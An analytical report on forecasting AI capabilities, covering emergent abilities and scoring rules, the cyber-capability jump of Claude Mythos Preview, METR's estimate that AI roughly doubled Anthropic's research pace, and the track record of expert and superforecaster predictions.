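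The number of correct steps rises by less than two, but the model goes from rarely completing the whole task to routinely completing it. A weaker model that gets each step right half the time will complete about one in 1,000 of these ten-step tasks. On a test with 100 of them, it will most likely score zero and appear to have no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by how far each was from the correct one, instead of marking it right or wrong, and found that scores improved smoothly with model size. They also tested the models on many more questions and found that small models that had seemed to fail completely did slightly better than chance.

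If the failure rate per step halves every year, from 20% to 10%, 5% and 2.5%, the success rate on a ten-step task will rise from 11% to 35%, 60% and 78%. Forecasters who tracked the individual steps could predict this rise while the overall score was still low. The calculation is approximate, because failures on different steps are usually related, and a model that corrects its own mistakes will do better than the calculation predicts. It also requires a task that can be divided into steps and graded on each one.

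But when the milestone is completing the whole task, the jump is real in practice. A program is of little use if one of its ten parts crashes, and an attacker who completes nine of ten steps has not broken in. A smoother score can give earlier warning of such a milestone, but it doesn't make the milestone arrive more gradually.

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring rule. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models gave increasing probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. They pointed out that this did not let anyone predict the scale at which the scores would rise sharply.

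Later experiments suggest that scoring explains many jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice test, to evaluate models at different points in their training. It measured performance with the Brier score and the probability of the right answer, both of which reward partial progress. Under either measure, performance began to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain level. If that level is the same for larger models, a company could use a scaling law to predict when its next model will cross it. But the company couldn't predict an ability that no model has yet shown, because it must first see some model cross the level.

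Whether a model learns a skill may also depend partly on luck. Training starts from random values, and Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same models repeatedly from different starting values. Depending on those values, the same skill could improve smoothly with scale or appear all at once. At some sizes the models fell into two groups, those that had learned the skill and those that had not, and the chance of being in the first group changed gradually with scale. The tasks were far simpler than the ones people worry about. If large models behave similarly, the best possible forecast for a model that a company trains only once is a probability that the skill will appear.

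### How many tasks follow the curve

Lourie and colleagues also counted how often the extrapolation works, using data from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), which had related loss to performance on 46 tasks. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, it was erratic, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction or improved suddenly.

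The two papers are compatible because the earlier one predicted only the average across many tasks and left individual tasks to future work. An average can be smooth because surprises on different tasks partly cancel out. A forecast of the average is good enough for a company deciding whether a training run is worth the money, but a government worried about one dangerous skill needs a forecast for that skill.

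The 39% also depends on the experimental setup. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a second project that had used some of the same training data. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in the first project but followed a clean curve in the second, where the questions had a different number of answer options. On a reading test, the second project found no trend because its models' losses were too similar to show one. Both projects used models much smaller than those companies sell. Lourie and colleagues think better methods might make more tasks predictable.

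*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to wrong options. A model that gives the right answer 40% and three wrong ones 20% each will choose correctly. If one wrong answer gets 45%, the model will choose that one, even though the right answer still has 40%. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probability of every wrong answer will change, as well as that of the right one.

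Some recent results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows training compute closely enough to be predicted from it without first estimating an intermediate measure. This is compatible with the lower count, because these benchmarks could easily be among the minority that scale predictably. *Small-Scale Experiments*, published in August 2026, still describes the record as mixed and concludes that a carefully chosen metric removes only some of the irregularity.

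A company that can't predict a model's score may still be able to predict which of two models will score higher. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) gives models a record of an expert's work on a task and measures how they process it, without asking them to do the task. These measurements could rank models on tasks that weren't used to develop the method. A ranking helps a company choose between designs, but it doesn't show whether the better design will reach a milestone.

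### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

The C in the scaling law is the compute used for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In 2023 a forecaster could ignore most of the training that came after pretraining. GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams before and after OpenAI used human feedback to turn it into an assistant.

Pretraining compute and loss are no longer a safe basis for predicting a model's abilities, because two models that match on both can have very different abilities. Companies now train models extensively with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and the models reason at length before they reply. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes how these two changes together let models solve problems with many steps.

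Small models may also be a worse guide to reinforcement learning than to pretraining. A small model that never solves a problem earns no reward for it, so it has nothing to learn from. A larger model that succeeds once in fifty attempts can learn from that success and improve quickly. Training runs would then show no gain until the model was large enough to succeed occasionally.

Thinking time causes a different difficulty, because a company can raise a finished model's score by letting it think for longer, without further training. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in twenty independent attempts. If a program can recognise the correct answer, the user can get most of that benefit by paying for more computation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a similar effect when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview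 on simulated computer networks. According to a summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), performance improved as AISI let the model use more tokens, up to 100 million, and was still improving beyond that.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues used past results from 38 models to test six methods of forecasting AI agents' abilities. For their forecasts, they used release dates to predict future models' ratings in head-to-head comparisons, then used those ratings to predict benchmark scores. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software development, they predicted that by the start of 2026 agents with a basic setup would succeed 54% of the time and the best agents 87%. The 33-point gap comes from how well developers get a model to use its abilities, which a formula based on training compute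 leaves out. Pimpale and colleagues did not account for models thinking longer and warned that their forecasts might therefore be too low.

A forecast of an agent's abilities therefore has to include assumptions about pretraining, reinforcement learning and the budget for each task. A company decides all three, but it may not have done so when it makes the forecast.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The purpose of forecasting dangerous capabilities is to give warning of jumps like this.

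Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, which mostly measures how well a model can exploit flaws. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A forecaster extending that trend in April would have expected a model this capable around November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

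At first, even the size of the jump was hard to see. Some testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5, and several benchmarks were nearly saturated. The difference became clear after researchers released harder benchmarks.

Epoch AI is less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws, because no unsaturated benchmark measures that skill. The number of serious flaws recorded across 21 notable organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, so part of the increase may reflect more searching rather than a more capable model.

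In its evaluation, AISI likewise described Mythos Preview as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend.

Anthropic may not have predicted the model's abilities before training began. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies the model, Anthropic writes that "early indications in the training" pointed to very strong general abilities. The company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour safety review before employees could use an early version widely, which it had never done before. Staff got access on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. The card's account of these decisions begins with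 the signs during training and mentions no earlier forecast. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Bloomberg that "within hours of getting the model, we knew it was different", as quoted in Futurism's *Myth or Legend?*. He seems to be describing a discovery rather than a confirmed prediction, although others at Anthropic may have expected the model's abilities.

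A scaling law might have predicted some of the jump in Mythos Preview's abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that a draft Anthropic announcement, leaked in March, described a new tier of model larger than the company's previous best. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview fits the existing trend once one allows for its size and the time since the previous model. On this view, the break was that companies could make models bigger again. A trend line based on release dates can't account for such a change in advance, but a company planning a larger model can put the planned compute into a scaling law.

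In its own explanation, Anthropic gives more weight to research. It combined hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into a single measure of general ability. In the period before Mythos Preview, this measure rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as it had earlier, depending on where the analyst places the change in slope. The uncertainty is large partly because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the new model. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers, and it has shared the details only with outside reviewers. A scaling law fitted to small models that used the new methods might have predicted those gains, but one fitted to models built with the old methods would not have. Anthropic does not know whether its later models will continue to improve at the faster rate.

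## When AI speeds up AI research

AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI, but the extrapolations discussed so far assume that people, money and chips set the pace of progress. If AI's help keeps shortening the time between advances, extending the past trend will give dates that are too late, and the error will be larger for forecasts further ahead.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system designing and developing its own successor without people. Anthropic writes that this hasn't happened yet and is not inevitable. Well before that point, AI can make a forecast wrong just by speeding up human researchers.

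### Where the loop can break

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages. Better models supply more research labour, more labour makes research more effective, and more effective research produces better models. Weakness at any stage can stop the loop from speeding up.

Better models may add little useful labour if they improve mainly at work that wasn't slowing research down. Having AI write code in minutes doesn't help much if a person still needs a week to decide which experiment to run. Davidson nevertheless became much more confident in this stage during 2026, because a moderate rise in test scores had led to a large rise in how much research work AI does.

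Extra labour is also wasted if researchers are waiting for computers. Suppose an experiment takes two days to program and three days to run. If AI makes the programming 12 times faster, the total falls from five days to about 3.2, so the researcher completes only 1.6 times as many experiments. Running several at once would help, but each one needs chips.

Research may also produce less progress as the easy ideas run out, though progress can get easier for a while. Davidson thinks some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, as it did when companies began using reinforcement learning heavily. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis from early 2026, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' compute. No slowdown had appeared by November, when METR's figure for growth was about tenfold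 a year, the same as in the analysis.

A formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses, shows how the stages combine:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labour without adding compute multiplies the rate of research by 2^0.55, or 1.46. Suppose that each doubling of a model's ability also doubles research labour. If each doubling of ability takes 1.3 times as much research as the one before, it will take 1.3/1.46, or 0.89, times as long, and progress will speed up. If it takes 1.6 times as much research, it will take 1.09 times as long, and progress will slow down even though AI helps just as much.

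### What shrinking doubling times do to dates

Call this fraction *q*. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *q* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

T × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

When *q* is below 1, qⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total stays below T/(1 − q) however many doublings there are. The table shows the result when the first doubling takes four months.

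| q | 3 doublings (8-fold) | 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (about a million-fold) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9.8 months | 18 months | 19.8 months | 20 months |
| 0.9 | 10.8 months | 26 months | 35 months | 40 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 40 months | 80 months | None |
| 1.1 | 13.2 months | 64 months | 229 months | None |

For a milestone three doublings away, such as a time horizon of one working month on METR's tasks, a forecaster who ignores the feedback will be wrong by a couple of months at most. A horizon of one working year is about six doublings away, so the feedback matters more. Reaching it would take 22 months at a steady 3.6 months per doubling, but about 13.5 months if *q* were 0.8.

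A few doublings are not enough to estimate *q*. After one year, ability would have grown 8-fold if *q* were 1, about 10-fold if it were 0.9 and about 17-fold if it were 0.8. The largest is a little over twice the smallest, but the upper end of METR's interval for a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 2.3 times the central estimate. Testing more models narrows the uncertainty, but only a limited number of leading models come out in a year. Most of the 20 months will have passed before the cases are easy to tell apart.

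Doubling times can also shrink without any feedback. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Its doubling time fell from about seven months to four. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. If both companies kept growing at those rates, the total's growth would level off at tenfold a year. Someone who fitted shrinking doubling times to the total would have predicted that it would keep accelerating.

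No real series can run to its mathematical limit. With *q* at 0.8, the twentieth doubling would take less than two days, which is too short to train a large model or even to test one. Limits on chips, electricity and experiment time would eventually stop the series. This is only partly reassuring for a forecaster, because a series that stopped after ten doublings would still have produced a thousandfold gain in 18 months instead of 40.

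### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has tried to measure the feedback from inside a company. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

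Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the evaluators saw scores for models Anthropic had not released, but did not ask for or receive a chance to try them. The evaluators also learned when each model had become available to most employees, which let them place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

METR estimated a twofold speed-up, with 1.3-fold and threefold also plausible. Most of the team, but not all, agreed with this estimate. It covers only well-specified tasks and compares Anthropic's pace in October 2026 with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

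Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Scores on this version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the analyst's choices. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

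The comparison period also matters, because Anthropic's progress was fairly slow before late 2025, which would make later progress look faster. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

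The unreleased models make it more likely that the pace of progress has really changed. The public models alone could be explained by a one-off jump with Claude Mythos Preview and then a return to the old pace. Mowshowitz points out that the internal models don't fit that explanation, and that the newest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also recalls that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

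Progress can be twice as fast without continuing to accelerate. The figure of 1.9 is an average over the period since October 2025, so it can't show whether each doubling was shorter than the last. Anthropic could have moved once to a faster exponential trend, with *q* equal to 1 from then on. Davidson makes a similar distinction, taking METR's results as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence.

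### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but calls this substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs of this. It mostly helped people try more ideas. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each one took a day or two to program. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

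In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how a 12-fold gain in personal speed can be consistent with a twofold gain in progress. Cotra took no part in METR's assessment and did not see the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

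The calculation assumes that ability grows through better software and more training compute. If each used to contribute one unit per year, doubling the total means going from two units to four. Compute still supplies one, so software has to supply three, which means software progress must be three times as fast. If software had contributed two-thirds of the old total, software progress would need to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

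Software progress in turn needs both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so progress grows with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times the labour.

That is close to the employees' 12, but both numbers are very rough. METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure also depends on how much compute is available for experiments. If that compute had also doubled relative to its old trend, tripling software progress would have taken 4.5 times the labour instead of nine times.

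### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. The removed information includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR reports Anthropic's explanation that the details "could accelerate other AI developers", and adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

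That reason is believable, since a rival would learn a lot from knowing which methods were working. But the redactions leave outsiders with only the benchmark index, which on its own is compatible with almost no speed-up, and they have to take METR's word that the rest of the evidence is stronger. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Halfway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between improving abilities and safety.

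The public record was less complete than the private one even before the assessment ended. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and described a true figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

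The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy makes this speed-up a milestone. Anthropic will count progress as "dramatically accelerated" when it sees, or expects to see, abilities advance twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI was contributing much, and when AI automation is a plausible cause. In a securities filing that Cotra quotes, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. Plausible estimates of the speed-up run from 1.3 to 3, so people who accept all of METR's evidence could still disagree about whether Anthropic has reached the milestone.

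In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in the company's own research. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

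In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. By then Google had released four Gemini 4 models in just over five weeks. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes the approach as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than an AI building its successor alone.

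With that looser meaning, both accounts can be true. AI might contribute a great deal to progress without speeding it up, if the work would otherwise have slowed down as ideas got harder to find. Things may also have changed between the two statements, and more frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster improvement. Kavukcuoglu gave no measured rate, so the October report is the better evidence about pace.

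The amount of work AI does is a poor substitute for such a rate. At Google, the share of code changes in which AI did about three-quarters of the work or more rose from nearly 44% in April to 91% in September, but around 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. At Anthropic, engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. A forecaster who treated either increase as a measure of research progress would have expected a far larger speed-up than anyone has found.

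### Compute as a brake

AI can write more code within hours, but new chips need factories, and data centres need power. A company's research compute may therefore grow much more slowly than the labour its AI systems supply.

Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how far a slowdown in chip supply could hold back software progress. Suppose a company's research compute had been growing sixfold a year and then grew only 2.5-fold in one year. With labour unchanged, sixfold growth would multiply the company's rate of software progress by 2.2 that year, while 2.5-fold growth would multiply it by 1.5. To make up the difference, its research labour would have to grow about twice as much that year as it otherwise would. A worldwide chip shortage need not slow every company this much, because a company can outbid rivals or move chips from serving customers to running experiments.

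The counterargument is that no one has yet observed such a slowdown. According to the summary of the assessment in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If the first doubling takes four months and *q* is 0.8, a year is long enough for a 17-fold gain. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, so outsiders can't judge how carefully METR was able to look for them.

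Economists have defended a strong version of the compute argument, in which progress can go no faster than its slowest-growing input. Davidson thinks the twofold speed-up rules this out, because labour accelerated and the growth of compute did not. He finds a later bottleneck more plausible. A company's existing chips might be enough for ten times as many experiments but not a hundred times as many. Some new algorithms may also help only in larger training runs, in which case better software would require more hardware.

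Tadepalli questions whether only labour accelerated. When researchers get through more ideas, their company has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test those ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute for experiments could still have grown faster. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the speed-up to below half. The formula gives a similar answer. If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour contributes 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

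This affects forecasts of when milestones will arrive and how much of the speed-up to credit to AI labour. If the speed-up needed more chips as well as more AI labour, the lack of a bottleneck so far is weaker evidence that none will appear, and the pace could fall when a company can no longer increase the share of its chips that goes to research. Tadepalli's argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, and companies rarely publish the figures that could settle it.

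Even if limited compute prevents runaway acceleration, Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster. A milestone that was three years away at the time of full automation would then arrive in 12 to 18 months.

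## How outside forecasters have done

Enough forecasts of AI milestones have now reached their target dates to test whether such milestones can be forecast. If they can't, the forecasts should look like guesses, with errors in every direction.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made the best-known early error when he wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. When Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later reviewed old predictions, they found that forecasters tended to place human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in. Sarma and colleagues think it is an open question whether researchers in recent surveys are responding to evidence or continuing this habit. The median date moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, or from 45 years away to 24, which is just inside Armstrong and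 Sotala's range.

By 2016, stories like Simon's had persuaded some people to discount any prediction of fast progress. Muehlhauser (2016) examined this for Open Philanthropy, a funder that was studying the risks of advanced AI. Discounting for hype would have made most of the forecasts from the next decade less accurate. Asterisk compared the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey with what AI could do six years later and judged the researchers' timing "just right". Since then, most forecasters, unlike Simon, have predicted slower progress than actually occurred.

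### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. By the time the institute published its first results, 38 of the questions had known answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI outcomes that later occurred.

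| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but over all 38 questions the two groups were nearly equally accurate. On green technology, the experts were further off. They expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters' was 0.32, and the actual figure was 0.01.

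On both AI and climate, the specialists expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The tournament is therefore weak evidence that AI experts know something that generalists don't. They may simply be enthusiastic about their subject, in a decade when optimistic forecasts about AI happened to be more accurate.

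The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and it probably beat a rule that predicts no change. But there was no sign that even the median beat a rule that extends the current trend. This is a problem for the sceptics as well as the forecasters. If progress were as unpredictable as the argument from discovery suggests, extending the trend should have worked poorly, but it did as well as any method the institute tested. However, the comparison covers all 38 questions, many of which were about things that change slowly.

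Accuracy on these questions is also very little help in deciding whose long-range views to trust. The institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and the probabilities they gave for various catastrophes by 2100. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

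### A panel overtaken by events

In the older surveys, different people answer each time, so the median may change only because the respondents did. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked the same panel new questions every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe its 339 experts as the sort of people officials would consult: highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. On most numerical questions, respondents give a range as well as a best guess. The typical expert spends 44 minutes on each survey.

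Several of the panel's forecasts proved too low almost immediately. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. Models reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, the median expert forecast scores of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The best score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

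Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a major update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so the panel's FrontierMath forecasts were for a slightly different test. If some of the old answer keys were wrong, even a perfect model would have lost marks. But the correction can't explain the whole surprise, because the best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, before the update. Todd, who was more bullish than most of the panel's other members, had predicted 32% for the end of 2026.

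The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and was out of date before it closed. One question asked how long a task any model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced the model about two weeks before the survey opened, so the panel had heard of it but didn't have its score.

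The same survey asked about AGI, which the institute defined as an affordable system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the desk work in every occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065. Because that date is conditional, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (half of 80%), not the even chance that people often quote. The overall chance reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065.

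Superforecasters gave a date of 2047, and experts gave 2050. The experts' date was 24 years away when they gave it, as was the date of 2047 that researchers gave in 2023. This may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with the habit Armstrong and Sotala found among forecasters of predicting that AI is 15 to 25 years away.

### Two Millennium problems

The largest misses concerned mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved questions as the Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians solved one over the next quarter century. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey on when AI would solve a problem of this rank. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054.

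The expert panel was less pessimistic in August and September 2025, but its question was easier because it also counted cases in which AI substantially helped people. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) puts the median expert's probability at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd wrote a month later that it seemed to be right, but that full validation could take several years. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's Claude model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams,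 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers the next day and found all the steps valid. The proof came less than two years after the December 2024 survey, in which researchers had expected a result like this to take about thirty years.

Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by December 2027 and calls that forecast "woefully off". Todd was wrong partly because he expected models to take much longer to solve the FrontierMath problems, and partly because he assumed that a model could get very good at hard problems with known answers and still be far from producing new ideas.

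This is the closest case in the record to what the sceptics describe. No AI had solved a Millennium problem, so forecasters had no trend to extend and had to guess how far one kind of ability was from another. Their guesses were too cautious. An official who had taken the sceptical argument to mean that such results must be far away would have been as surprised as the researchers.

### People who came closer

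At the start of 2025 a project called the AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the year's progress, and 421 people did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Question | At the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
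| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasts were good, at least for the benchmarks. Two of the five were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI progress can't be forecast at all, or that everybody underestimates it.

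The respondents were unusual, however, in that most had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, though the difference could easily be chance. The data therefore don't suggest that the group did well only because it expected fast progress in a year when progress was fast. It more likely did well because respondents had to forecast only one year ahead and the survey showed them current scores. Many of the written explanations relied on extending a trend. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, which Epoch AI attributes to respondents judging by how hard the test looked instead of extending its past scores.

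In Todd's assessment of the past 18 months, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while company leaders were on the whole slightly too optimistic. Todd gives examples for each group but no common score, so the ranking is an informed judgment rather than a measurement.

Todd's account of what went wrong is more useful than the ranking. In early 2025 there were signs that progress had sped up the year before, but nobody knew if the faster pace would last. Todd often chose a forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Choosing the midpoint is a reasonable response to that uncertainty, but a forecaster who does it should expect to be wrong whichever trend holds, by about half as much as if they had chosen the wrong trend.

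The other mistake was to measure progress in percentage points. When scores are low and progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 10% to 20% takes no longer than going from 2% to 4%. On FrontierMath, extrapolating the odds of a correct answer instead could give an accurate forecast, but the result depended heavily on the starting date. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 assumed that the odds would keep multiplying at the past year's rate. From 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% a year later, the odds rose about 34-fold. Nine more months at that rate would give a score of about 90%, close to the 94% that models reached. But OpenAI's o3 had raised the record from 2% to 24% in the last days of 2024. Starting from 24%, the odds had only a little more than doubled over the year, and the same method gives 55%, so moving the start date by a few days changes the forecast by 35 points.

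Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports being more accurate afterwards. Of five formal forecasts that can already be judged, three were within Todd's stated range and two were much too slow. One of the three, that leading AI companies would be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, may still prove too high.

### Grading AI 2027

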